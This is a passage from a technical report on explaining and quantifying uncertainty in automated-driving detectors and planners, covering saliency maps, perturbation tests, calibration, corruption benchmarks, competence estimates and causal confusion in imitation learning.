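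With 5,000 masks, Petsiuk and colleagues needed about 70 seconds per image to compute saliency maps for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage detector, on a data-centre graphics processor. The same runs can be used to explain every detection in the image.

D-RISE can produce a map for an object that the detector missed, because a person can draw any box as the target. In one image, the detector missed a backpack, but the map highlighted its straps. The network had evidence for a backpack and probably lost it at a later stage, for instance when it discarded overlapping boxes. An engineer would fix this differently than if the network had never learned what a backpack looks like.

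Petsiuk and colleagues also tested D-RISE on a fault they had planted. They put a blue dot at the corner of every fire hydrant's box in the training images and trained YOLOv3 on them. When they moved the dot elsewhere, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant in empty background, and the map highlighted the dot. They give examples but don't count how often the map did this. This is still better evidence than a map that merely looks sensible, because they knew in advance what the map should highlight.

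Transformers, the type of network behind many recent detectors, offer a third source of maps. The network divides the sensor data into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. It also has a set of object queries, further lists of numbers, each of which can turn into one detection. In a step called cross-attention, the network compares each query with every token and computes

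attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V.

Q holds the queries, K and V hold two versions of the tokens (one for matching and one for content), and d is a scaling constant. For each query, the softmax turns the comparisons into positive attention weights that add up to 1. The query receives the tokens' content in proportion to these weights. To make a map, an engineer lays the weights over the patches they belong to.

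| Method | What it needs from the model | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Internal values and gradients | One backward pass per score |
| RISE | Inputs and outputs only | 4,000 to 8,000 forward passes per image |
| D-RISE | Inputs and outputs only | About 5,000 forward passes per image, for all detections |
| Attention weights | The weights themselves | No extra passes, only some averaging |

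An approval authority or a crash investigator may prefer the slow methods because they can wait two minutes for a map, and D-RISE works even if the detector's maker refuses to reveal the software. In a vehicle on the road, only the attention weights require almost no extra computation.

### The Aachen detector

In *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps*, Beemelmanns, Zahr and Eckstein (2023) first applied the idea to a six-camera detector without LiDAR. Its transformer repeats attention in six layers, and for a pedestrian each layer weighted a different part of the body, most often the lower torso and legs. They concluded that a map from one layer would be incomplete.

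*Towards Trustworthy and Explainable AI for Perception Models* (Beemelmanns, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) added LiDAR. It used CMT, an existing transformer that detects objects in three dimensions. CMT divides the LiDAR scan, seen from above, into a grid of 180 × 180 cells and each of six camera images into 40 × 100 patches. This gives 32,400 LiDAR tokens and 24,000 camera tokens, or 56,400 in total. The detector has six layers, each with eight "heads" that compute attention in parallel using different learned settings.

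The first step is to extract the cross-attention weights while the detector runs. Each layer produces one weight for every combination of head, query and token.

Most queries never become a detection, so the second step discards them. The software keeps the K highest-scoring queries, then removes any below a confidence threshold. Without this selection, the map would include weights from queries that don't correspond to any object on the road.

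The third step averages the remaining weights, first over the six layers and then over the eight heads. Beemelmanns and colleagues call this Mean-Fusion. For example, if a network had two layers and two heads, and a query's weights on one LiDAR cell were 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the fused weight would be 0.4.

To draw one map of the whole scene, the software takes each token's highest fused weight across all queries. It then separates the LiDAR tokens from the camera tokens and resizes each set to match the original scan or image.

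The same weights yield a sensor-contribution score, which is the share of all attention that falls on a given sensor. For sensor m, the score is

C_m = (fused attention on the tokens of sensor m) / (fused attention on all tokens),

with both amounts summed over the selected queries. Consider an invented car with one LiDAR and two cameras, where the detector has found a van and a pedestrian. To keep it small, the LiDAR has two tokens and each camera has one.

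| Detection | LiDAR cell A | LiDAR cell B | Front camera | Right camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Pedestrian | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Highest weight, for the map | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The two detections have a total attention of 2. The LiDAR's share is (0.40 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.25)/2 = 40%, the front camera's is (0.45 + 0.10)/2 = 27.5% and the right camera's is (0.05 + 0.60)/2 = 32.5%. The right camera has 60% of the attention for the pedestrian. An engineer might reasonably worry that glare on that camera's lens could make the car miss the pedestrian.

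However, the percentages are easy to misread. The LiDAR supplies 32,400 of the real detector's 56,400 tokens, so it would score 57%, and each camera about 7%, even if attention were spread evenly across all tokens. A display showing "LiDAR 57%" may therefore suggest that the detector relies more on LiDAR, when the figure only reflects the size of the LiDAR grid. Dividing each score by the sensor's share of the tokens would correct for this.

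The score also measures attention, which may not match how much the detector depends on a sensor. A detector could assign 60% of its attention to a camera and still detect the pedestrian with the camera switched off, because the LiDAR data is enough. Testing for dependence requires switching the camera off and checking whether the pedestrian is still detected.

### Masking what the map marks

The Aachen researchers tested their maps on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. In the positive perturbation test, they removed the areas with the most attention first. They deleted every LiDAR point in the selected grid cells and replaced the selected camera pixels with the image's average colour. If the map is faithful, detection should fail quickly. In the negative test, they removed the areas with the least attention first, and detection should keep working for a long time.

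They repeated this at increasing levels of masking, up to 100%, and measured performance with the nuScenes Detection Score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how reliably the detector finds objects with how accurately it describes them. The area under the resulting curve (AUC) summarises each test and, on their scale, equals 100 times the average score across all masking levels. Their detector scores 0.729 on undisturbed data, so a curve that never dropped would have an AUC of about 73.

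| Method | Positive test (lower is better) | Negative test (higher is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random masking | 52.19 | 52.47 | 0.28 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.34 | 60.45 | 43.11 |
| Max-Fusion | 12.89 | 65.52 | 52.63 |
| Last-Layer | 11.21 | 64.61 | 53.40 |
| Mean-Fusion | 12.22 | 65.65 | 53.43 |

Max-Fusion takes the highest weight across the layers instead of the average, and Last-Layer uses the sixth layer alone. The last column is the second result minus the first.

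All the attention maps did far better than random masking and clearly better than Grad-CAM. Beemelmanns and colleagues say that Mean-Fusion has the best overall trade-off, but it leads Last-Layer by 0.03 points, and they report no margin of error. Last-Layer did about one point better on the positive test and about one point worse on the negative test, so on these figures, averaging over layers made no practical difference.

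This is surprising because the 2023 experiment suggested the opposite. On the camera-only detector, Beemelmanns and colleagues found that Max-Fusion and a version of Grad-CAM adapted to transformers did best, while the last layer alone did worse than any method that combined layers in the same way. Between the two studies, Grad-CAM went from joint first to last among the real methods. It is hard to say why, because the detector, the sensors and some details of the masking all changed. A manufacturer shouldn't assume that the best method for one detector will also be best for its next detector, or even for a new version of the same detector.

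The comparison with random masking also makes the maps look better than they are. Random masking removes scattered pixels and cells, which a network can often infer from their surroundings. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed this with small blurred patches, which classifiers filled in "quite remarkably". Attention maps mark connected regions, such as a whole pedestrian, so masking them leaves less information from which to infer what is missing. A tougher baseline would remove random connected patches of the same size, or everything inside the detector's boxes. Masking the boxes would probably do very well in the positive test without explaining anything, since a detector can hardly find objects that have been removed.

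Another limitation is that the test masks one combined map for the whole scene and measures how well the detector finds all the objects. The results therefore support the claim that the detector needs the highlighted areas taken together. They do not show that the heat on the van's door explains the "barrier" detection, which is what the engineer wants to know. Testing that would require masking the areas linked to one detection and checking whether that detection disappears while the others stay.

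The table omits D-RISE, which Beemelmanns and colleagues considered but found infeasible to run with several cameras and LiDAR. At 25 milliseconds per forward pass, 5,000 masks would take about two minutes per scene, and the full detector may well be slower and need more masks. That rules out live use and makes a test on the whole dataset very slow. But maps for 200 scenes would take about seven hours at that speed, so a comparison on a small sample looks possible. Such a comparison would have been valuable because D-RISE directly measures the effect of hiding parts of the input, while attention is only an indirect sign of that effect.

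### Does attention show what caused the detection?

The best-known objection to attention maps comes from research on language. In *Attention Is Not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied networks that classify texts and found that attention weights often agreed poorly with gradient-based measures of which words mattered. They could also replace the weights for a given text with very different ones and get almost the same prediction, so neither set of weights can be taken as the reason for it.

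Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention Is Not Not Explanation*, also from 2019. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights for one text at a time while leaving the rest of the network alone, so no trained network had produced the substitute weights. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete networks to reach similar predictions with different attention, the resulting weights were less useful than the originals for guiding a simpler model. They also argued that an output can have more than one valid explanation. They concluded that whether attention explains anything depends on the model and on how one defines explanation, and that researchers should test it each time.

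*Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) lists several later papers that still criticise attention-based explanations as unfaithful. Beemelmanns and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace as a reason to run perturbation tests, which is the right response and consistent with the reply.

Attention maps from detectors need particular caution. The attention formula multiplies each weight by the token's content V, so a token with a large weight but content close to zero stands out on the map while contributing almost nothing. Each token also contains information from neighbouring areas, blended in by earlier parts of the network. Finally, the queries exchange information with each other in a separate step called self-attention, so if the query for a cyclist picks up something from the query for the van, the cross-attention map for the cyclist won't show it.

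A second objection, which applies to saliency maps in general, is that they may not reflect what the network has learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained networks' weights with random numbers and found that some popular methods produced nearly the same maps as before. As Petsiuk and colleagues recount, such maps can resemble the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without using the model. People find these maps convincing because outlines coincide with objects.

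D-RISE passed this check because random weights turned its maps into noise. The 2023 attention maps also passed. Beemelmanns and colleagues also tested a half-random version, with a trained image-processing part and an untrained transformer. Its maps were mostly noise but still had some highlights on relevant objects, so a little of what looks like the transformer's reasoning comes from the image features. They did not report the same check for the LiDAR-camera detector in 2026.

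*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) points out that failing a sanity check reveals a problem, but passing one is not enough to justify full trust. A saliency map can depend on what the network has learned and still mark the wrong places.

The third objection concerns masking, which both D-RISE and the perturbation tests rely on. A street scene with a grey hole in it is unlike anything in ordinary training data, so a detector may fail on it either because the hole removed important evidence or because the image is too unusual. Masks can also add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues describe how an oval region revealed on a plain background might lead a classifier to predict a balloon. In traffic, a detector might still classify a pedestrian-shaped grey patch as a pedestrian, and the score would then fall too slowly.

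In one of their tests, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko reduced the problem by revealing the image on a blurred background instead of a plain one, which creates fewer sharp edges. The Aachen team's training may also help a little, since it sometimes blanked out an entire sensor, so missing data was not completely new to the detector. However, losing a whole camera is very different from losing only the part of an image that showed a cyclist. Comparing methods at the same level of masking helps too, because they all disturb the image, though some do so in stranger ways than others. In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues suggested retraining the network on masked images to make the holes familiar, but the retrained network is no longer the one in the car.

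According to Seth and Sankarapu, faithfulness scores change with the colour or value that replaces the hidden parts of the input and with the order in which researchers remove those parts. Fresz and colleagues cite a benchmark in which different measures of map quality partly contradicted each other. A company could therefore choose the test that suits its method, and an authority comparing two manufacturers would have to set the same procedure for both.

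Fresz and colleagues use a test that needs no masking. They join four photographs into a square, two of which show the target class, and measure how much of the heat falls on those two. For example, heat for "tabby cat" should not fall on a sports car. The measure assumes that the evidence for a class lies in the pictures with that label, which is reasonable for cats and cars. The measure is harder to apply to traffic, where the surroundings are often legitimate evidence. A detector might properly use the road surface to judge a car's distance.

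For LiDAR, evidence from outside the Aachen group is consistent with its results. *OccAM's Laser* (2022) extended masking to 3D detectors by removing parts of the point cloud. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) combined the maps for individual objects into one map per class and found similar patterns across scenes, datasets and detectors. Disturbing the regions marked in these maps harmed detection more than disturbing regions uniformly. The experiment was meant to expose weaknesses, but it also serves as a perturbation test that keeps changes to the LiDAR data within physical limits instead of removing parts of it. The results suggest that relying on a few regions is itself a weakness in a detector, because dirt or a parked car may cover them.

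### In a car and on a website

The Aachen researchers installed a version of their system in karl, a research vehicle. They switched off the cameras to avoid having to synchronise and calibrate them with limited training data, and used two front LiDARs and a smaller grid of 128 × 128 cells. They then trained the detector further on their own recordings. On a powerful desktop graphics card, the detector took 24.4 milliseconds per scan on average and less than 28.8 milliseconds in 99% of cases. A LiDAR that scans ten times per second leaves 100 milliseconds to process each scan, so the detector is easily fast enough on this card, but a production car may not have one like it.

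A dashboard screen shows the detections with the attention map laid over the LiDAR points, along with the detector's uncertainty and documents about the model and its data. The prototype shows that attention maps can be generated live in a vehicle. It does not show that these maps are faithful, because the perturbation tests used a version of the detector with six cameras and different data. The detector in the car uses no cameras, so the sensor-contribution score can no longer show whether it relies on vision or LiDAR.

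AITHENA's partners at the University of Wuppertal chose D-RISE, a slow method, because they wanted one that every partner could use on any type of network. They wanted it to show which features a detector relies on, what biases it has learned and why it misclassifies particular objects. They extended D-RISE from one image to several cameras and applied it to PETR, a camera-based detector. Aranjuelo and colleagues, who report the work, call the results promising but give no test figures.

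They also built an online demonstrator in which visitors can draw objects into a picture or paint over parts of it and see how the detections change. This comes closer to a counterfactual explanation than a heat map does. A visitor who paints over the van's door and sees the barrier detection disappear learns something about what caused that detection, at least in that picture. In mid-2025 the demonstrator still ran without a graphics processor, which made it slow.

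Aranjuelo and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in both approaches. The Wuppertal method so far works only with cameras, is slow, and responds to background that may be unrelated to the detection. Saliency maps in general do not show how a network combines features to reach a decision, and they do not guarantee that the network treats different people equally. A map can highlight a wheelchair user in one picture, but finding out whether the detector misses wheelchair users more often requires counting misses across many pictures.

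The Wuppertal method doesn't need the model's internal parameters, which protects the manufacturer's secrets but not the privacy of people in the camera footage. Privacy is therefore less convincing than the other strengths listed for the method.

Aranjuelo and colleagues write that a saliency map "is not an accountability mechanism" and can only help people understand what happened. This fits Bovens's definition of accountability, since the map doesn't oblige anyone to answer questions. It can still be evidence in a dispute if someone has kept it or can recompute it.

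The choice of method affects whether an investigator can examine a missed detection. The Aachen maps cover only detections above the confidence threshold, so if a car hits a pedestrian whom its detector missed, the map contains nothing about the pedestrian. An investigator could draw a box around the pedestrian and run D-RISE to see whether the network had responded to any part of the body, but only if the manufacturer had saved the raw sensor data and the exact version of the software the car was running.

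## How a vehicle reports uncertainty and the limits of its competence

A saliency map can show an engineer that a detector relied on the van's open door, but the map may look much the same whether the resulting "barrier" detection is almost certainly right or little better than a guess. To tell the difference, the engineer needs an estimate of the detector's uncertainty. The decision module needs that estimate even more, because it must act on the detection within a fraction of a second.

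AITHENA counts uncertainty estimates as part of transparency. Aranjuelo and colleagues list detailed information about model uncertainty as a strength for transparency, but note as a weakness that it explains neither the detection nor the uncertainty. This fits the broad meaning of transparency, since it is useful to know that a vehicle is 40% confident it has detected a barrier, even if nobody can explain the figure. Aranjuelo and colleagues claim no benefit for accountability, although an investigator could see from a log of stated confidence that a car drove on despite a warning.

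### Noisy data and unfamiliar objects

Uncertainty has two main sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. A cyclist 80 metres away may return only a few laser points, too few for even an excellent detector to determine the exact position. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what a model has learned, for example because its training data contained no cargo bikes. More training examples would help with the cargo bike, but the vehicle would need a better sensor or a lower speed to deal with the distant cyclist.

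*VoxSAOR* (2026), a work on mapping the space around a vehicle, draws the same distinction. Heidrich, Beemelmanns and colleagues (2025) point out in *OCCUQ* that the two are hard to separate in practice. Fog, for instance, makes images noisier and may also be rare in the training data.

A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks separately, as a "deep ensemble", and measure how much their outputs differ. Another method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network several times with random parts switched off. Both multiply the computation required, so the Aachen researchers looked for methods that need only one run.

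### Predicting a variance and correcting the confidence

For their LiDAR-camera detector, Beemelmanns and colleagues added a component that predicts a variance for each coordinate of a box's centre. The variance σ² describes how widely the true value is likely to scatter around the prediction. The training loss for the centre is

L = ½ · Σ [(x̂_i − x_i)² · e^(−u_i) + u_i], summed over the three coordinates,

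where x̂_i is the predicted coordinate, x_i the true one and u_i the logarithm of the predicted variance. The first term equals the squared error divided by the variance, so a large error is expensive if the network predicted a small variance. With that term alone, the network could lower its loss by predicting a huge variance every time. The second term prevents this because it grows with the variance. For any given error, the loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error.

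Suppose one coordinate of the cyclist's position is wrong by 0.5 metres. If the network predicts a standard deviation σ of 0.5 metres, that coordinate adds −0.19 to the loss. A standard deviation of 2 metres adds 0.72, and one of 0.1 metres adds 10.2. In this case, training penalises overconfidence far more than excessive caution. The network can't calculate its error in advance, but it can learn which objects and distances usually go with large errors. For an object unlike anything in the training data, the predicted variance may be badly wrong.

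The detector computes the confidence of each detection from an internal score z, called a logit, with the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Networks often produce confidence values that are too high, and two simple corrections are

- temperature scaling: p = sigmoid(z/T)
- Platt scaling: p = sigmoid(a · z + b).

A logit of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88. A temperature T of 2 lowers this to 0.73, while Platt scaling with a = 0.5 and b = −0.5 instead lowers it to 0.62. A temperature above 1 moves every confidence towards 0.5, whereas Platt scaling can also shift them all up or down. Developers choose T, or a and b, using labelled data after training the network.

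A detector's confidence should be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the detector is right. Researchers measure calibration by grouping detections by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its share of correct detections.

| Average confidence | Detections | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
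| 0.40 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0 |

The detection calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of detections: 0.5 · 0.10 + 0.3 · 0.20 + 0.2 · 0 = 0.11, or 11%.

The Aachen detector started with a similar error of 11.601%. Temperature scaling reduced it to 1.597% and Platt scaling to 1.018%. Accuracy did not change, as expected, because these corrections normally preserve the ranking of the detections. Temperature scaling also improved the predicted variances, but much less for the direction an object faces than for its position.

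These figures have two limitations. Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted the corrections on 30% of the nuScenes validation set and tested them on the other 70%, so the test scenes came from the same sensors and collection of recordings. They also calibrated the LiDAR-only version in their research vehicle but report no calibration error for it.

The other reason is that calibration error leaves out much of what matters in traffic. It covers only the detections the system made, so a missed pedestrian has no effect on it. A detector with no calibration error can also be useless as a warning system. In the example, 63 of the 100 detections were correct, so a detector that gave every detection a confidence of 0.63 would be perfectly calibrated overall, but nobody could use its confidence to tell a correct detection from an incorrect one.

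### Fog, snow and missing cameras

*MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests detectors in worse conditions by degrading the nuScenes recordings in ten ways, each at three levels of severity.

| Corruption | Sensors affected | From mildest to most severe |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Cameras | More and more image noise |
| Brightness | Cameras | More and more overexposure |
| Missing camera | Cameras | Each frame has a 20% to 60% chance of being lost |
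| Fewer points | LiDAR | 70% to 90% of points removed |
| Fewer beams | LiDAR | 16 to 4 of the original 32 beams left |
| Fog | Both | Visibility of 300 m to 50 m |
| Snow | Both | 5 to 70 mm per hour |
| Motion blur | Both | More and more jitter |
| Spatial misalignment | Both | 1° in 20% of the data to 3° in 60% |
| Temporal misalignment | Both | 20% to 60% chance of a frozen frame |

The street scenes stay the same, so a drop in performance must come from the corruption. Recordings of real fog are more realistic, but they are expensive to collect and label and often come from different sensors.

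The benchmark's relative score compares a detector with a baseline, BEVFusion. For each type of corruption, the researchers add up a detector's nuScenes Detection Scores at the three severities, divide by the baseline's total and subtract 1. If a detector scores 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40 in fog and the baseline scores 0.55, 0.45 and 0.40, the result is 1.50/1.40 − 1, or about 7%. They then average the results for all ten corruptions. A score of 7 therefore means that the detector did about 7% better than BEVFusion under corruption, not that corruption reduced its performance by only 7%.

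CMT, the detector used for the Aachen saliency maps, scored 0.932 after ordinary training. Beemelmanns and colleagues then trained it with all the LiDAR data or all the camera data hidden in some examples, so that it had to learn to work with either one alone. Its score rose to 7.161, and it also performed slightly better on undamaged data. The largest gains were for misaligned sensors and for LiDAR with fewer beams. In bright, dark or blurred scenes it remained slightly worse than the baseline.

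The same training improved four of the six detectors tested but made TransFusion and BEVFusion less robust, possibly because of how these two combine sensor data. TransFusion chooses its candidate objects from LiDAR alone, so damage to the LiDAR data affects every later step. CMT keeps LiDAR and camera data separate until the queries draw on both. The 2026 work describes CMT as the most robust of the detectors compared, although in 2025 Aranjuelo and colleagues had already reported 7.391 for another detector, MEFormer.

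### Recognising unfamiliar input

Robustness reduces errors in bad weather but does not eliminate them. The car is safer if its stated confidence falls when its accuracy does.

Heidrich and colleagues used a model that divides the space around the car into cubes half a metre wide and predicts what, if anything, occupies each one. For every cube, the network computes a list of numbers called features. After training, they recorded the features from the training data and fitted a bell-shaped distribution to those of each class, such as "car". When new features fall where the fitted distribution has low density, the training data contained few similar examples, so the software reports high epistemic uncertainty.

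They checked whether this uncertainty was higher for corrupted scenes than for clean ones. Given one random scene of each kind, their method assigned the corrupted one higher uncertainty about 80% of the time, compared with about 70% for an ensemble of five networks and 50% for guessing. Their method took 0.45 seconds per scene and the ensemble took 2.11 seconds, but a car at 40 km/h still travels 5 metres in 0.45 seconds.

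With only the front camera corrupted, the figure fell sharply to about 58%, not far above guessing. Dirt on one lens is a common fault, and on these results the method would often fail to flag it.

Raising the temperature when a scene looked unfamiliar lowered the model's confidence. On corrupted data, this halved its calibration error from 0.0352 to 0.0171. The ensemble reached 0.0173 with the same adjustment, so the main advantage of the new method is that it needs less computation.

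*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to object detectors. It measures how closely each object query resembles the queries that led to correct detections in training, and adjusts the confidence and variances accordingly. The table gives calibration errors in per cent for a LiDAR detector, with a separate Platt correction for each object class.

| Method | Familiar data | Corrupted data |
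|---|---|---|
| No correction | 15.509 | 22.490 |
| Platt scaling | 2.311 | 7.037 |
| Platt scaling adjusted for familiarity | 2.224 | 6.777 |

Ordinary Platt scaling still helps a great deal on corrupted data, but its error triples. The adjustment recovers only 0.26 of the 4.7 points lost. It helped more with a camera detector trained and calibrated on scenes from Boston and tested in Singapore, where it lowered the error of isotonic regression, another correction method, from 5.137% to 3.645%.

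On familiar data, deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout did slightly worse than no correction. To combine several runs, the software has to decide which boxes belong to the same object, and it often merged neighbouring traffic cones or barriers. This is a problem with applying these methods to crowded scenes and doesn't show that they fail for every kind of model.

The familiarity adjustment failed in a more worrying way on the predicted variances for position. In simulated snow, it halved their error compared with ordinary temperature scaling. But with spatially misaligned data, it raised the error from 7.632 to 8.949, which was worse than leaving the variances uncorrected. One likely explanation is that a car in a slightly rotated LiDAR scan still looks ordinary. The software would then treat the input as familiar and report no extra uncertainty, even though the car is in the wrong place.

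### Estimating the planner's competence

The perception module can be certain about every object in a scene that the planner was never trained to handle. AITHENA's partner TNO, a Dutch research organisation, therefore estimates the competence of the network that plans the vehicle's path. Aranjuelo and colleagues describe how this works:

1. Convert the planner's training data into a knowledge graph of vehicles, lanes and the relations between them.
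2. Search the graph for eight patterns, such as entering a roundabout, approaching a pedestrian crossing or following another vehicle.
3. Describe the current scene in the same way and calculate how well the training data cover the patterns in it.
4. Estimate how complex the scene is.
5. Calculate competence = coverage · (1 − complexity).

In an invented example, a scene with coverage 0.8 and complexity 0.25 has a competence of 0.6, while a roundabout with coverage 0.1 and complexity 0.5 has a competence of 0.05. An engineer can see whether a low value comes from poor coverage or high complexity, which they couldn't tell from a neural network's single confidence value.

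TNO tested the measure on a planner trained with data from Singapore and evaluated in Boston. If the measure works, the planner's errors should be smaller where competence is higher. They were only slightly smaller, with correlations between competence and four error metrics ranging from −0.087 to −0.103. The correlations are statistically significant, but competence accounts for only about 1% of the variation in error. This result meets the loose target of KPI_12, but the relationship is far too weak to use for deciding when a car should stop relying on its planner.

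Aranjuelo and colleagues suggest that the planner may sometimes do well in unfamiliar scenes, and that the graph may leave out things that affect the planner's performance. The second explanation seems especially plausible. Traffic drives on the left in Singapore and on the right in Boston, but none of the eight patterns captures this difference or a parked van that blocks the view. In the van scene, measured competence might be high because the scene contains a straight road and an intersection, both common in the training data.

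TNO also planned to use competence and context to assess the risk of the vehicle's actions. The report lists this as a possible use of the graph but describes no test of it.

### Acting on uncertainty

A decision module could use predicted variances to choose a safe distance. Suppose a car's planned path leaves a gap of 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist. If the standard deviation of the cyclist's sideways position is 0.3 metres, the true position is within about 0.6 metres of the estimate 95% of the time, and the car can pass. If the standard deviation is 1 metre, the range is about 2 metres, so the car should slow down and stay behind. Low competence could also trigger a lower speed or a switch to a simpler fallback system.

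A car may need to act on a detection even when its confidence is low. If hitting a cyclist is 1,000 times as bad as slowing down unnecessarily, the car should slow down whenever the probability of a cyclist in its path exceeds 0.1%, assuming that slowing down prevents the collision. Yet Beemelmanns and colleagues discarded every detection with a confidence below 0.3 before they measured calibration, so their results do not show whether such low probabilities are reliable. They expect their estimates to support risk-aware decisions but did not test whether a car drives more safely with them.

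Confidence scores, variance estimates and checks for unfamiliar features all fail when the model is confidently wrong. If a van's door closely resembles the barriers in the training data, the detector may report a barrier with 95% confidence and a small variance, and the door's features may look familiar. Even a well-calibrated detector is wrong in about one in twenty detections made with 95% confidence. A cautious threshold doesn't help either, because none of these measures suggests a problem. If the detector misses an object altogether, it produces no bounding box, so the planner receives no variance estimate for it.

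The car has a better chance of catching such errors if it compares sources that fail in different ways. The engineering company IDIADA, another AITHENA partner, developed software that predicts where each object should be and compares the prediction with what each sensor measures. Aranjuelo and colleagues give the conflict score

C = Σ r_iᵀ · S_i⁻¹ · r_i, summed over the sensors,

where r_i is the difference between sensor i's measurement and the prediction, and S_i describes how large a difference the software expects. For a single measurement that is off by 2 metres when the expected deviation is 1 metre, the score is (2/1)² = 4.

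When the car ahead moved out of the lane, the score exceeded 4 in about 24% of frames, mostly because the camera was less precise at long range. When another car moved into the lane at short range, the score never exceeded 2. The score also rose when a car ahead changed speed, because the software assumes constant speed, so a high score doesn't always mean a sensor is wrong.

Sensors can also agree and still miss a hazard. In the van scene, the camera and the LiDAR agree because neither detects the cyclist behind the van. Unless the software treats the space behind the van as unknown, the message from the roadside unit is the only sign of danger.

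## Explaining predictions and driving decisions

A low confidence value can justify slowing down near a van, but it doesn't explain why the car braked hard instead of steering around it. An engineer can check a detection by looking at whether, for example, a barrier was actually there. A driving decision is harder to check because it depends on what a cyclist, the driver behind and the car itself would have done over the next few seconds, and only one of the possible outcomes occurs.

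Predictions about other road users are easier to check than decisions. Researchers can compare a forecast from a model like those in AI4CCAM, which predict how pedestrians and cyclists will behave, with what the person did a few seconds later. But a correct forecast doesn't prove that the model used a sensible cue. To predict that a woman will cross, it might rely on her having turned her head towards the traffic, or on the fact that most people in the training recordings crossed at that corner. A model that relies on the corner will be unreliable on other streets.

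### Copying a driver without copying the reasons

Many planners learn by imitation. Developers record human drivers and train a network to produce the same steering and braking from the same inputs. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates how this can go wrong. Network A receives an image of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Network B receives the same image with the dashboard covered. Both reproduce the recorded driving well. On the road, B brakes for pedestrians, but A has learned to brake only when the light is on, mistaking an effect of braking for its cause.

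The dashboard is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from a driving simulation in the video game GTA V. The researchers who ran it trained two identical networks and gave only one the car's recent path.

| Measure | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error on recorded driving (perplexity, lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
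| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with more information copied the recordings more closely but drove worse. The collision figures vary a lot between runs, but this network did worse on all three driving measures.

The likely reason is that the recent path shows what the driver was just doing, and a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. The network can therefore learn to copy the previous action, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem. In the recordings, a human had a good reason for each previous action. Once the network drives, the previous action is its own, so it can repeat a mistake indefinitely. Developers call a test on recordings "open-loop" and a test in which the network's actions change what happens next "closed-loop". An open-loop test can easily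 miss the problem because copying the previous action works in the recordings.

De Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can drive using any subset of its inputs, then finding the subset that gives the best driving. To find it, they either ask an expert what to do in selected situations or let the network drive with different subsets and measure how well it does. Three inputs have 8 subsets, but twenty have more than a million, so the method estimates each input's value from a sample of subsets. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a later method that needs no expert, but applies it only to two simple control tasks, neither involving traffic.

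A passenger who sees network A brake near a pedestrian would assume that it braked for the pedestrian. An explanation method that produces whatever people find plausible would give the same reason and hide the fault.

### Planners that show some of their working

Some planners produce readable intermediate results. One example is a cost map, a grid that assigns a penalty to each part of the road, so an engineer can see that the planner gave the space beside the van a high penalty. Other planners score several candidate paths. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) describes models that rate each candidate on collisions, drivable area, traffic lights and progress. In the van scene, keeping speed might score 0.95 for progress and 0.35 for avoiding collisions, while braking might score 0.40 and 0.98. These scores help explain why the vehicle did not keep going, but they don't explain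 how the model arrived at the 0.35.

AITHENA's hybrid planner, which the RWTH Aachen team built for Use Case 3, displays attention over objects. It combines a neural network with written rules, and Aranjuelo and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Describe the car, the other road users, the route, the traffic lights and the yield lines as vectors, each with a bounding box.
2. Feed the vectors to a transformer, which predicts a path for the car and short-term movements for the others.
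3. Read off the attention weights as a measure of each input's importance.
4. Pass the path to an optimiser, which adapts it to rules, for example on what the vehicle can physically drive.

Each input is a whole object rather than an image patch, so an engineer could read the result as "van 0.6, traffic light 0.1". The doubts about attention in detectors also apply here, and Aranjuelo and colleagues report no masking test for the planner's attention maps.

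The team trained the network on nuPlan, a public driving dataset recorded mostly in the United States and Asia, and added simulated driving on a digital copy of a German test track. Earlier versions performed poorly in closed-loop driving, so the team gave the network explicit data about the car's own motion. In the three examples they show (driving straight, turning left and turning right), the predicted path almost matches the recorded one and starts at the car's actual speed.

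This fix is somewhat suspect because data on the car's own motion made the imitator in GTA V drive worse. Current speed reveals less than a whole recent path, and a planner needs to know the speed to produce a path the car can follow. But Aranjuelo and colleagues don't test whether the network now relies too much on speed.

In a closed-loop simulation of a left turn, the car followed its planned path but crossed the boundary of its route. The team traced this to the training data. The network had learned to copy the simulator's built-in driver, which cuts the same corner. The optimiser had no rule about route boundaries, so it allowed the path. The team could find the cause because they could compare the network's path with the optimiser's and look up the training examples. They don't mention the attention maps.

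The results are plots for a few scenes, with no collision rate or average error, so they don't show how often the planner makes such mistakes.

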